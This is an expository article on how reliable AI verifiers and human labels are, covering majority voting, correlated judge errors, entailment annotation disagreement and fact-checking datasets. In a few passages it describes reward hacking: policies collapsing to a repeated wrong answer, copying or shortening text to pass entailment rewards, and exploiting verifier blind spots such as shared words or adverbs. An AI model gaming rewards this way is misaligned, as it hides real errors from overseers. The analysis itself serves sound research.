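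The majority vote here decides whether a particular reported error is real, and a few confirmed reports outweigh any number of analyses that found nothing. This suits proofs, where errors are easy to miss. Suppose a verifier notices a certain error in 30% of its readings. With nine independent readings, a majority will report the error only about 10% of the time, less often than a single reading would, but at least one will report it 96% of the time.

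Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that majority voting barely changed how well a model graded olympiad proofs, whereas rejecting a proof at the first reported error steadily improved the grading as they added readings. But each added reading is also another chance for a false alarm. If errors were independent across readings, a verifier that wrongly objects to a sound proof in 5% of readings would reject 37% of sound proofs after nine readings.

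How serious that is depends on the model. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had given full marks but GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor flaws that could reasonably count either way, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were nonsense. For a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense.

### What agreement among copies can show

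Repeated verdicts from one model show the verdict it usually gives, which is useful because any single verdict may be a lapse. The figures from ScalePRM give some idea of how much repetition helps. If each of 16 verdicts independently had a 76% chance of being right on every step, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In practice, the majority agreed with the researchers 89% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from the researchers' own mistakes, but much of it probably comes from steps that the model misjudges in most of its verdicts, and more votes would only confirm those errors.

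*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model repeats a wrong answer. Members of a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from several OpenAI models. For about three-quarters of the questions in a difficult science set, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the shared answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones would make fewer mistakes on these questions. The more lasting finding is that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than those of a smaller model in the same family but were no more accurate.

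Agreement is an even worse guide once a policy is rewarded for it. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a policy for matching the most common of its own 16 answers. For a while this worked about as well as using an answer key, but after 150 rounds of training, accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Gadetsky and colleagues met a related problem when they trained a verifier without an answer key, using a model's own probabilities for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Their method scores several solutions together, and the score could be very high if the labels put the first error at the same place in every solution, wherever the errors really were, so they had to add a correction.

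Using different models helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In their main panel, ten judges built from five open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Two copies of a model that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. At 0.37, sixteen judges would be worth about 2.4, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.7. ScalePRM's 16 verdicts came from one model with one set of weights, so their errors may well be more closely related than that.

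More accurate judges were no more independent. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, across several hundred models, that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. A panel of strong judges can still be the most accurate panel available, as it was on that benchmark, but agreement among its members is only slightly stronger evidence than one member's verdict.

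Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and its majority verdict was barely more accurate than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right in more than 99.9% of such cases. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of the 100 people who had labelled that pair of sentences, and on many of the pairs those people had disagreed.

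## Entailment models and disagreement over what follows

The task Kohli gave those nine models is called natural language inference (NLI). A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open, which is labeled neutral. If the premise is that a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, then "she is outside" is entailed, "she is in her living room" is a contradiction, and "she has brown hair" is neutral.

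An entailment model can serve as a verifier with little extra work. The developer supplies a document, or the reasoning so far, as the premise, and the next step as the hypothesis. The verdict depends on what the premise includes. Step 4 of the flag solution gives Ana's spending as 88 euros. That follows if the premise includes step 3, which gives the price of the flags as 86 euros. If the premise contains only the question and the number of founding members, step 4 contradicts it, because the correct total is 98 euros.

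### Logic or ordinary readers

In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. The organisers of the first entailment competitions chose a looser test. Under their definition, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used, one text entails another if people who read the first would normally conclude that the second is "most likely true". Ido Dagan and colleagues, who wrote the definition, assumed a reader with ordinary background knowledge and expected to refine the definition later.

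The two standards can conflict in either direction. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), give the example of a report that most of the passengers in a crash survived. Readers infer that some died, although the report would still be true if everyone had lived. Conversely, axioms may logically imply a theorem whose proof is a major intellectual achievement, and no typical reader would infer it. This second conflict matters for grading mathematics because a valid step in a hard proof can fail the ordinary-reader test.

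*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) summarises a dispute that soon arose over the definition. In 2005 Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch asked for a more precise, linguistic definition that would limit how much world knowledge could enter an inference and separate entailment from implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and that language technology should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. He would have accepted the inference about the dead passengers, which Zaenen and her colleagues would have kept apart from entailment.

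The field never formally settled the matter, but the large datasets followed Manning. SNLI (2015) pairs image captions with hypotheses that crowd workers wrote and judged, and MNLI (2018) does the same for letters, fiction, telephone conversations and other kinds of text. In their test data, five people labelled each pair and the majority label became the official answer.

Korman and colleagues later found a flaw in the ordinary-reader definition. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer that they are reading something, but the sentence doesn't entail that. They propose that a text T entails a hypothesis H if a typical reader would be justified in inferring what H states from what T states. On this view, a majority vote is only evidence of entailment, because most readers can be wrong about what they are justified in inferring. But somebody then has to decide when an inference is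 justified, and Manning wanted to leave that kind of ruling to ordinary readers.

### Splits that persist with more labels

A majority vote makes most sense if annotators who disagree are making random errors around one right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this assumption. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 crowd workers rate each pair on a slider that ran from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

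If the disagreement were noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve, wide for hard pairs and narrow for easy ones. The researchers fitted one curve to some of the ratings, then a mixture of as many curves as those ratings supported, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs needed only one curve, but for 20% of pairs the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. In general, the extra curves improved the predictions. In one pair, people disagreed over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

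In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context, even though readers may fill in details differently when context is missing. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for pairs of single words, 0.41 for pairs of sentences, and 0.56 for a sentence judged against a whole paragraph. Raters who saw only the words generally agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought that picnicking was ruled out, and a smaller group thought that it was still an open question.

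Longer texts also tire raters more, which could increase the variance in their answers even if they interpret the text the same way. But fatigue should scatter the answers rather than split them into two groups. The measure of this split rose from words to sentences, but not significantly from sentences to paragraphs.

A year later, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each sentence pair. It includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, chosen because only three of the original five annotators had agreed. About 40% of applicants for the labeling work failed a short entry test of easy pairs, and about one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer.

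The new majority label differed from the official one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Nie and colleagues picked contested pairs, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary ones. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets from which the pairs came.

The researchers also had a separate group of 100 annotators label 200 pairs from each source. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance between the two groups' answer distributions was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. No model they tested came closer than 0.22. So the splits are reproducible, but this doesn't make both sides right, because two large groups would probably also produce the same split if a confusing sentence made everyone guess.

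### What one label discards

Three pairs from ChaosNLI show how much can be lost when five labels become one.

| Premise, shortened | Hypothesis | Five old labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sunrise, a person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | 3 entailed, 2 neutral | 50 entailed, 50 neutral |
| A woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 3 entailed, 2 neutral | 7 entailed, 93 neutral |
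| He saw Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of pistols | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire | 2 entailed, 3 neutral | 94 entailed, 5 neutral, 1 contradicted |

Both answers to the parachute pair are understandable. A reader who thinks of a parachute as a way of getting down safely will accept the hypothesis, but one who pictures a paraglider out for pleasure will not, since nothing in the premise suggests danger.

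The official label is "entailed". If half of all annotators would accept the inference, a panel of five will return that label half the time. A classifier trained on the official label learns to put the probability of entailment near 1, whereas one trained on all 100 labels would learn to put it near 0.5. With only the official label, a developer also can't tell this pair from one on which everybody agrees, and so can't pick out the doubtful cases for closer review.

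The other two pairs raise a different problem, because annotators can agree almost completely on each pair without applying a consistent threshold across pairs. The instructions for ChaosNLI defined entailment as "definitely correct", which is stricter than "most likely true". This may be why 93 people would not infer music from headphones. But 94 inferred from the cocked pistols that Adrin was preparing to fire, which isn't certain either.

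### Mistakes and legitimate variation

Repeating the labelling can't show which minority answers are mistakes, so Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked annotators for their reasons. Four people with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 contested MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a sentence explaining each label. They could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, each of them judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

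In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the maximum price can't be inferred from the minimum, and all four later accepted their reasons. One chose entailment, but all four, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation. The fourth chose contradiction because the text mentions cents and not $5. That annotator also had second thoughts, but two of the other three found the explanation acceptable. It counts as an error under the study's rule, although a majority vote among the other three would have accepted it.

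The table shows how the review changed the labels. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the level expected by chance.

| Labels kept | Agreement | Different labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those their own authors still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those most of the other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

About 15% of the distinct labels were errors by the study's rule, and on 188 of the 500 pairs at least one annotator rejected their own explanation. Even so, many pairs kept more than one label. Agreement rose partly because the procedure discards unpopular answers. Annotators had also read their colleagues' reasons before rejecting any explanations, so some may have been persuaded by an argument instead of noticing a mistake.

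Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these judgments to find the source of the disagreement. When they treated the consensus label as the truth, ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. This result is weaker than it seems because they identified ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves. When they counted an answer as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the differences between pairs almost disappeared, while the differences between annotators were large.

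Some annotators were consistently stricter judges than others. Some also accepted each other's reasoning more often than their strictness and the difficulty of the sentence pair would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is mostly systematic, which means that hiring different annotators would produce a different standard. This result is tentative because the study had only four annotators. They also warn that two people may agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences.

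### Whether clearer guidelines would help

There is some evidence that the disagreement is mostly carelessness and that better instructions would remove it. Most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs showed a single cluster of ratings, the later studies deliberately chose contested pairs, and a good number of VariErr's labels were removed after a second look.

Some disagreement also comes from failures of imagination, which training might reduce. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) attributes its annotators' disagreements to the difficulty of imagining a scenario other than the first one that came to mind. An annotator who hasn't thought of the paraglider has overlooked a case rather than read the parachute sentence differently, and might change their answer if told to look for a situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false.

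For the remaining cases, guidelines can produce agreement only by choosing an answer. A rule that swatting always involves force would settle one of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs, but some people would still understand the word differently. Zaenen and her colleagues wanted something close to such rules, and they may be right for a verifier, because a model in training needs a consistent target. Annotators would then agree because they had followed the rule, so their agreement would not be evidence that the rule was right.

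*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes a way to avoid some of these rulings. A system would detect that a pair is ambiguous, write out the possible readings, and classify each one. The parachute premise could become one sentence about an emergency descent, which entails the hypothesis, and another about a pleasure flight, which doesn't. This wouldn't help with the headphones example, where people picture the same scene and differ only on how sure they need to be.

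### What early models learned from the labels

Models trained on these labels also learned unintended habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the official label for about 67% of SNLI pairs and 53% of MNLI pairs, compared with about a third for random guessing. Crowd workers asked to write a false statement about a photograph often used words like "nobody" or "sleeping", so the classifier could often predict the label from the wording.

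In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) exposed another shortcut with a test set called HANS. Its sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Leading models of the time, trained on MNLI, usually labelled such pairs as entailed.

Those classifiers are obsolete, but any learned verifier could fail in a similar way. High accuracy on test pairs drawn from the same dataset as the training pairs didn't reveal the shortcut, because the shortcut worked on those pairs too. Errors tied to shared words are systematic, so a policy trained against such a verifier could exploit them by repeating words from the source text.

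Models also did worse on pairs that people disagreed about. In the 2020 experiments by Nie and colleagues, models matched the human majority about 90% of the time on the pairs with the most agreement and little more than half the time on those with the least. More accurate models were not consistently better at predicting how people's judgments would divide.

### Reasoning models on contested pairs

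In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on ChaosNLI, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. The models were 61% to 69% accurate on the MNLI pairs. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019 that had been trained on this task, scored 64% against the new majority labels. When the second group of 100 people labelled a sample of these pairs, their majority matched the first group's 86% of the time, so the models could have scored higher. The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than these seven, but the study is still useful for understanding the effect of reasoning.

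Chen and colleagues compared each model's probabilities for the three labels before and after it reasoned. On the MNLI pairs, reasoning lowered accuracy in five of the seven models, but it brought the probabilities closer to the human distribution in six. They then gave each model the reasoning that the others had written. The choice of reasoning text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in distance.

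The written reasoning almost completely determined which label received the highest probability, but had little effect on how the model divided the rest. A verifier's explanation may therefore reliably indicate its verdict, but not how much people would dispute it.

The type of training may also matter. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers to models trained on human preferences. The tasks were detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and choosing the more helpful chatbot reply. The models trained on verifiable answers came closer than the others to the split among human annotators in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% on items with high disagreement, so the weakness is specific to contested cases.

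Ni and colleagues also found that estimates of human disagreement depend heavily on how the model is asked. Asking a model what proportion of people would choose a label nearly always gave a better estimate than sampling its own answer ten times. Chen and colleagues instead estimated the split from the probabilities the model assigned to the first word of its answer. Those probabilities may therefore understate how well their models can estimate human disagreement, though neither study tested this on entailment.

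*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (September 2026) compared 13 models with human coders at labelling texts for research. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' average agreement with a coder whose labels the researchers had set aside was about 0.89 for clear texts and 0.66 for ambiguous ones. On the texts that divided people, the models also disagreed more with one another, and most were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A developer could run several models or prompts on a step and treat disagreement as a warning that the step is contested.

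### From a label to a policy

Entailment labels influence a policy's training when developers use an entailment model as a reward. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a summarization policy this way in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. The article was the premise and the summary the hypothesis, and the policy received a higher reward when the entailment model rated the summary as supported by the article. This method doesn't require a human-written summary for comparison.

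A text entails its own sentences, so a policy can earn a high reward by copying. It can also do so by writing less, because a short summary contains fewer claims that might fail. Roit and colleagues examined these trade-offs and penalised the policy for moving too far from the original summariser. Human evaluators rated the new summaries as more faithful to the article, better at selecting the important information and more concise. The improvement in selection suggests that the policy didn't simply leave out whatever was hard to support. The greater conciseness is harder to interpret, because it is desirable in a summary but also makes the entailment test easier to pass.

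Contested inferences create another problem. Suppose a policy trained with GRPO, the method that compares answers within a group, writes four summaries of the parachute caption. Three stay close to the original wording and score 1. The fourth describes the person as falling to safety. A verifier that had learned the official label would also score the fourth at about 1, so the policy would learn nothing from the group.

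A verifier that had learned the even split would give the fourth summary 0.5. The mean would be 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.217, giving the fourth summary an advantage of (0.5 − 0.875) / 0.217, or −1.73. If it had contained a plain falsehood and scored 0, its advantage would also have been −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, and with it the disagreement that the score had preserved. If half of readers accept one inference and nobody accepts another, training would discourage both equally, and it would favour summaries that stay close to the source.

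The same problem could affect reasoning steps, even in mathematics. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) applied the three labels to mathematical text and reports that experts could still disagree, and that models' labels varied less than people's. A step grader built on such a model would tend to give one confident answer where mathematicians might disagree about how much a step may leave unstated.

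In all these tests, annotators and models were given the premise. When a step makes a claim about the world, someone first has to find the text that should support it, as the annotators of the fact-checking dataset FEVER did.

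## Fact-checking labels and claim-by-claim factuality scores

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 185,445 short claims with verdicts, built to train and test automated fact-checkers. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences on popular Wikipedia pages and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or replacing one country with another. In a second task, annotators who did not know the source sentence searched Wikipedia for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". If they marked a claim as supported or refuted, they also had to select the sentences that justified the verdict.

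The verdicts are relative to the introductions of Wikipedia pages as they stood in June 2017. The researchers avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting. Wikipedia pages also sometimes contradict each other. One listed Pakistan's economy as 41st in the world and another as 42nd, so a verdict on either figure could depend on which page the annotator opened.

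To measure agreement, the researchers had five people label each of 7,506 claims. Fleiss's kappa, an agreement score on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68. The researchers also checked 227 examples themselves and found only four wrong verdicts. A more common fault was a correct verdict backed by sentences that didn't establish it.

### How much evidence is enough

The guidelines told annotators to imagine having only the selected sentences, and to ask whether these gave stronger reason to believe the claim or to disbelieve it. That sounds like weighing probabilities, but the researchers wanted something stricter. Their example is the claim "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer makes the claim less likely, but people can hold two citizenships, so annotators were supposed to choose "not enough information" unless they found something more explicit,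 such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. (Even that wouldn't quite settle it, since she could have applied again.)

Other examples are more lenient. The guidelines accept a mention of "the series finale of Friends in 2004" as refuting the claim that David Schwimmer finished acting in the show in 2005. The paper also counts "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" as evidence against the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, although the reader has to know that Hawaii isn't part of Fiji. Annotators had to use common sense without relying on their own knowledge of the world, and they often had to decide for themselves how to distinguish the two.

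After consulting the organisers, the annotators added rules for difficult cases. They decided that claims using "many", "rarely" or "famous" are ambiguous, that a Wikipedia article calling someone an actor can't refute the claim that they are a lawyer, and that someone who won five Academy Awards also won three. The last rule matches the position of Zaenen and her colleagues in the dispute over entailment, because most people who hear that an actor "won three" would assume that the total was three. Some of the agreement among FEVER's annotators therefore probably comes from shared rules on questions that would otherwise have divided them.

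The third verdict also depends on how hard someone looked. Officially, it meant that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim. But annotators saw only the introductions of the most relevant pages, plus any others they chose to add, and had a suggested limit of two to three minutes per claim. For a sample of claims, experts searched all of Wikipedia without a suggested time limit, and the ordinary annotators had found 72% of the experts' evidence. That gap overstates the problem, because much of the missed evidence was redundant. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of films.

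*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a competition based on the dataset. The organisers had people annotate any new evidence that the competing systems retrieved, then added it to the test set.

### What models learn about missing evidence

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested how much evidence a model needs before it gives a verdict in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. They started with claims that three models had classified correctly, deleted a phrase or a sentence from the evidence, and ran the models again. Separately, three annotators judged whether the remaining text was still enough. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81, though their task was easier than FEVER's because they were given the text.

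The researchers chose 3,000 cases, divided equally by how the models had responded. When all three models rated the remaining evidence sufficient, the annotators disagreed with them in 430 of 1,000 cases. When all three rated it insufficient, the annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000. The models therefore often missed gaps in the evidence but rarely reported false ones.

The models detected 63% of the gaps left by a deleted date, but only 21% of those left by a deleted adverb or similar modifier. If "heavily" is deleted from a source that says a writer heavily revised a screenplay, the source no longer supports a claim that the revision was heavy. A verifier with this weakness errs systematically, and a policy trained against it could exaggerate with adverbs with little risk of penalty.

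Those models are obsolete, but newer ones can also be reluctant to choose the third verdict, "not enough information." *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that larger language models tended to avoid it because they were more confident in their answers. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026) cites similar work in which large models answered questions when the retrieved text was insufficient, while small ones sometimes abstained even when it was sufficient.

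Training data must include examples of insufficient evidence, and these are difficult to supply because someone has to make them. FEVER's annotators recorded no sentences for the insufficient-evidence verdict, so Thorne and colleagues tried two substitutes: a random sentence from Wikipedia, and a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. A classifier trained with random sentences did better when researchers gave it the right evidence (88% accuracy against 81%). But it did worse (24% against 33%) in a full system that had to find its own evidence and got credit for a supported or refuted verdict only if that evidence was right. The classifier had learned to treat text on the wrong subject as insufficient evidence, but real searches usually return text on the right subject even when it doesn't settle the claim.

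Qiu, Han and Huang studied this effect with scientific claims in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026). They trained copies of one small classifier on different kinds of insufficient evidence, then tested the copies on 54 passages. Human reviewers had confirmed that each passage was related to its claim but didn't settle it.

| Insufficient evidence used in training | Share of the 54 recognised as insufficient |
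|---|---|
| An empty placeholder | 0% |
| Unrelated text | 22% |
| Related text that falls short | 69% |

The classifier trained on placeholders recognised other placeholders perfectly. On the 54 passages, it was wrong with high confidence, assigning almost no probability to the third verdict. A developer who saw only the first score would conclude that the classifier could judge whether evidence was sufficient.

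Good examples are also hard to make. Two annotators reviewed 250 passages that Qiu and colleagues had selected as related to a claim but insufficient to settle it. The annotators rejected about 11%, some because the passage did settle the claim.

Some researchers drop the third verdict. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of tests for whether a text is consistent with its source, reuses FEVER but counts both refuted and unsettled claims as "inconsistent". This is reasonable for a summary, which should contain only what its source supports. But when the text answers a general question, this labeling gives a true statement missing from Wikipedia the same grade as a false one.

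### Claims that nobody has refuted yet

A system that follows FEVER's design refutes a claim by finding text that contradicts it. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) that such text often doesn't exist when a false claim is new. In 2020, for example, a rumour spread that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. No reliable source had reported that it wouldn't, because nobody had a reason to. Fact-checkers refuted the rumour by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, an oil harvested from sharks.

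To find out how common this is, the researchers read the articles in which PolitiFact and Snopes, two American fact-checking organisations, had refuted 100 claims. They set aside 25, such as those that depended on a doctored image. For 65% of the rest, the fact-checkers relied on knowing where the claim came from, which let them show, for example, that it misread a law or repeated a satirical article. They refuted only 27% with evidence that directly contradicted the claim, and judged another 7% false because no trustworthy evidence supported them.

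FEVER's rules would give many of these claims a different verdict. One was that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate. No comparable official figures existed, and the fact-checkers rejected the claim because it rested on a decade-old report. An annotator following the Shakira rule would have had to choose "not enough information". The professional standard puts the burden of proof on the person making the claim, whereas FEVER's puts it equally on both sides. Either is defensible, but a model trained on a mixture of such labels would be given conflicting verdicts on claims that the sources neither confirm nor contradict.

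Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 fact-checking datasets. In the ten with real misinformation, the evidence was either insufficient or included text that existed only because someone had already checked the claim. In the largest, 70% of the false claims came with such leaked evidence, often a page from a fact-checking site. A model can score well on those claims by finding the earlier verdict in the evidence.

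### Ambiguous claims and conflicting evidence

Sometimes the evidence is good but the claim is ambiguous. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) built a dataset by turning yes-or-no questions from a search engine into claims, which annotators checked against whole Wikipedia articles. A passage about the United Kingdom supports the claim that the legal drinking age is 18, while a passage about the United States refutes it. The person who typed the question presumably had a country in mind, but the claim doesn't name it.

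In 2021 the researchers used a statistical method to reduce the annotators' answers to one label. The final version, published in 2024 as *AmbiFC*, treats the disagreement as information. Across about 10,000 claims, it found that annotators disagreed most where a claim left something unspecified or the evidence made it only probable. The researchers trained models to predict how the annotators' answers would divide, much as *ChaosNLI* had proposed for entailment.

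*AVeriTeC* (2023) contains 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. It adds a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for disagreement among sources, because sources can legitimately interpret the same events differently. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), which describes a competition based on the dataset, gives the example of the claim that the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Such a claim can be accurate or misleading depending on which years the speaker picks.

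The dataset's standard of sufficiency is also looser than FEVER's. Suppose the claim is that half of a group had received a vaccine by 1 February, and the evidence shows that 33% had by 31 January. An annotator may reject the claim because so large a jump in one day is unlikely. FEVER's annotators could not reject a claim, such as that Shakira is Canadian, just because the evidence made it unlikely.

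The fourth verdict covers both conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which are different situations because a speaker can cherry-pick from figures that nobody disputes. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to search the web and check claims, defines the label as credible evidence on both sides with no sufficient basis for resolving the conflict. This definition leaves out cherry-picking, although the training data includes AVeriTeC.

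Systems have done badly on this label. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), a report from one of the competing teams, gives a score close to zero for it and attributes this to the small number of examples, under 7% of the training data. In the second competition, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, no system scored above 0.1 on either the conflicting or the not-enough-evidence class. Having too few examples is a plausible cause, but a label that mixes two ideas would be hard to learn even with plenty of them.

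### Whether professional fact-checkers agree

Datasets like AVeriTeC take their claims from professional fact-checkers, whose methods are disputed. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers have no defensible procedure for choosing which statements to check, so a tally of one politician's false statements may reflect how the statements were chosen more than how truthful the politician is. They also objected that fact-checkers sometimes treat a statement containing several facts as one and sometimes split it up, and that they rate predictions and causal claims as if these were simple matters of fact. Uscinski and Butler traced these habits to a belief that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for honest political disagreement.

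Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in 2015 that some questionable examples do not discredit fact-checking as a whole, and that the leading American fact-checkers usually reached similar conclusions when they examined the same claims. Uscinski answered that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. Agreement is still some reason to trust their conclusions, because fact-checkers publish their evidence and readers can inspect it.

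Later measurements seem to support both sides. Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both outlets had rated only about one statement in ten, and their ratings of those statements had a kappa of 0.52. They agreed fairly well on plain truths and falsehoods but much less on statements in the middle, such as those rated "half true". *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers* (2023), by Lee, Xiong and colleagues, matched 749 claims checked by both PolitiFact and Snopes and found one real conflict after allowing for minor differences in the ratings.

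The two results are compatible because Lim kept the fine gradations, while the later study looked for contradictions. Agreement also depends on which claims are chosen. Two fact-checkers can easily agree about an obvious hoax, and Glockner and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact selected in 2021 were correct. They also cite a 2021 study in which Nieminen and Sankari judged 11% of PolitiFact's claims uncheckable. Fact-checkers' verdicts are therefore a good source of labels for clear falsehoods, but Uscinski and Butler's criticism still applies to half-truths and predictions.

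### Scoring a text claim by claim

A long answer from a language model contains many claims, so a single verdict on all of it is not very informative. The usual method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims.
2. A search tool retrieves passages that bear on each claim.
3. A second model, or the same one with a different prompt, judges whether the passages support the claim.
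4. A program divides the number of supported claims by the total.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this approach. It split biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. Human annotators found support for 58% of the facts in the biographies ChatGPT wrote at the time. Each fact is marked either supported or unsupported, so a true detail that Wikipedia omits lowers the score.

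SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google introduced in *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), searches the web instead. It first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. A language model then sends several queries to Google, reads the results and gives a verdict. Song, Kim and Iyyer objected that earlier methods treat every claim as checkable, although advice, opinions and hypothetical examples are not. Their *VeriScore* (2024) therefore extracts only the claims it classifies as verifiable.

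Each of these designs moves a decision from a person to a model. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), by contrast, annotators gathered about five passages per claim by hand and recorded whether each source was reliable and whether each passage was enough by itself. They could collect fewer if those sufficed and more if the topic was controversial. An automatic scorer usually combines these judgments into one verdict.

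Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with the human labels from *FActScore* on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Some of those 76 may reflect a wider choice of sources rather than better judgment, because the human annotators had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could use the whole internet.

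### Splitting and padding

As with reasoning steps, the score depends on how the text is divided. Take the sentence "Marie Curie, a Polish-born physicist and chemist, won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912." The second date is wrong, because she won that prize in 1911. A model could split the sentence into five claims: she was born in Poland, she was a physicist, she was a chemist, she won in 1903 and she won in 1912. Four are right, so the score is 0.80. If the model makes one claim about who she was and another about her prizes, the score is 0.50. If it leaves the sentence whole, the score is 0. It could also add two implied claims to the five, that she won a Nobel Prize and that she won more than one. Six of the seven would then be right, for a score of 0.86.

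Wanner, Ebner and colleagues confirmed in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) that the same text's FActScore changes with the splitting method. Qiu and colleagues cite further work from 2025 that found the same sensitivity in verification more generally. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same splitter. Uscinski and Butler's complaint about journalists also applies to splitters, although splitters are consistent enough for researchers to study.

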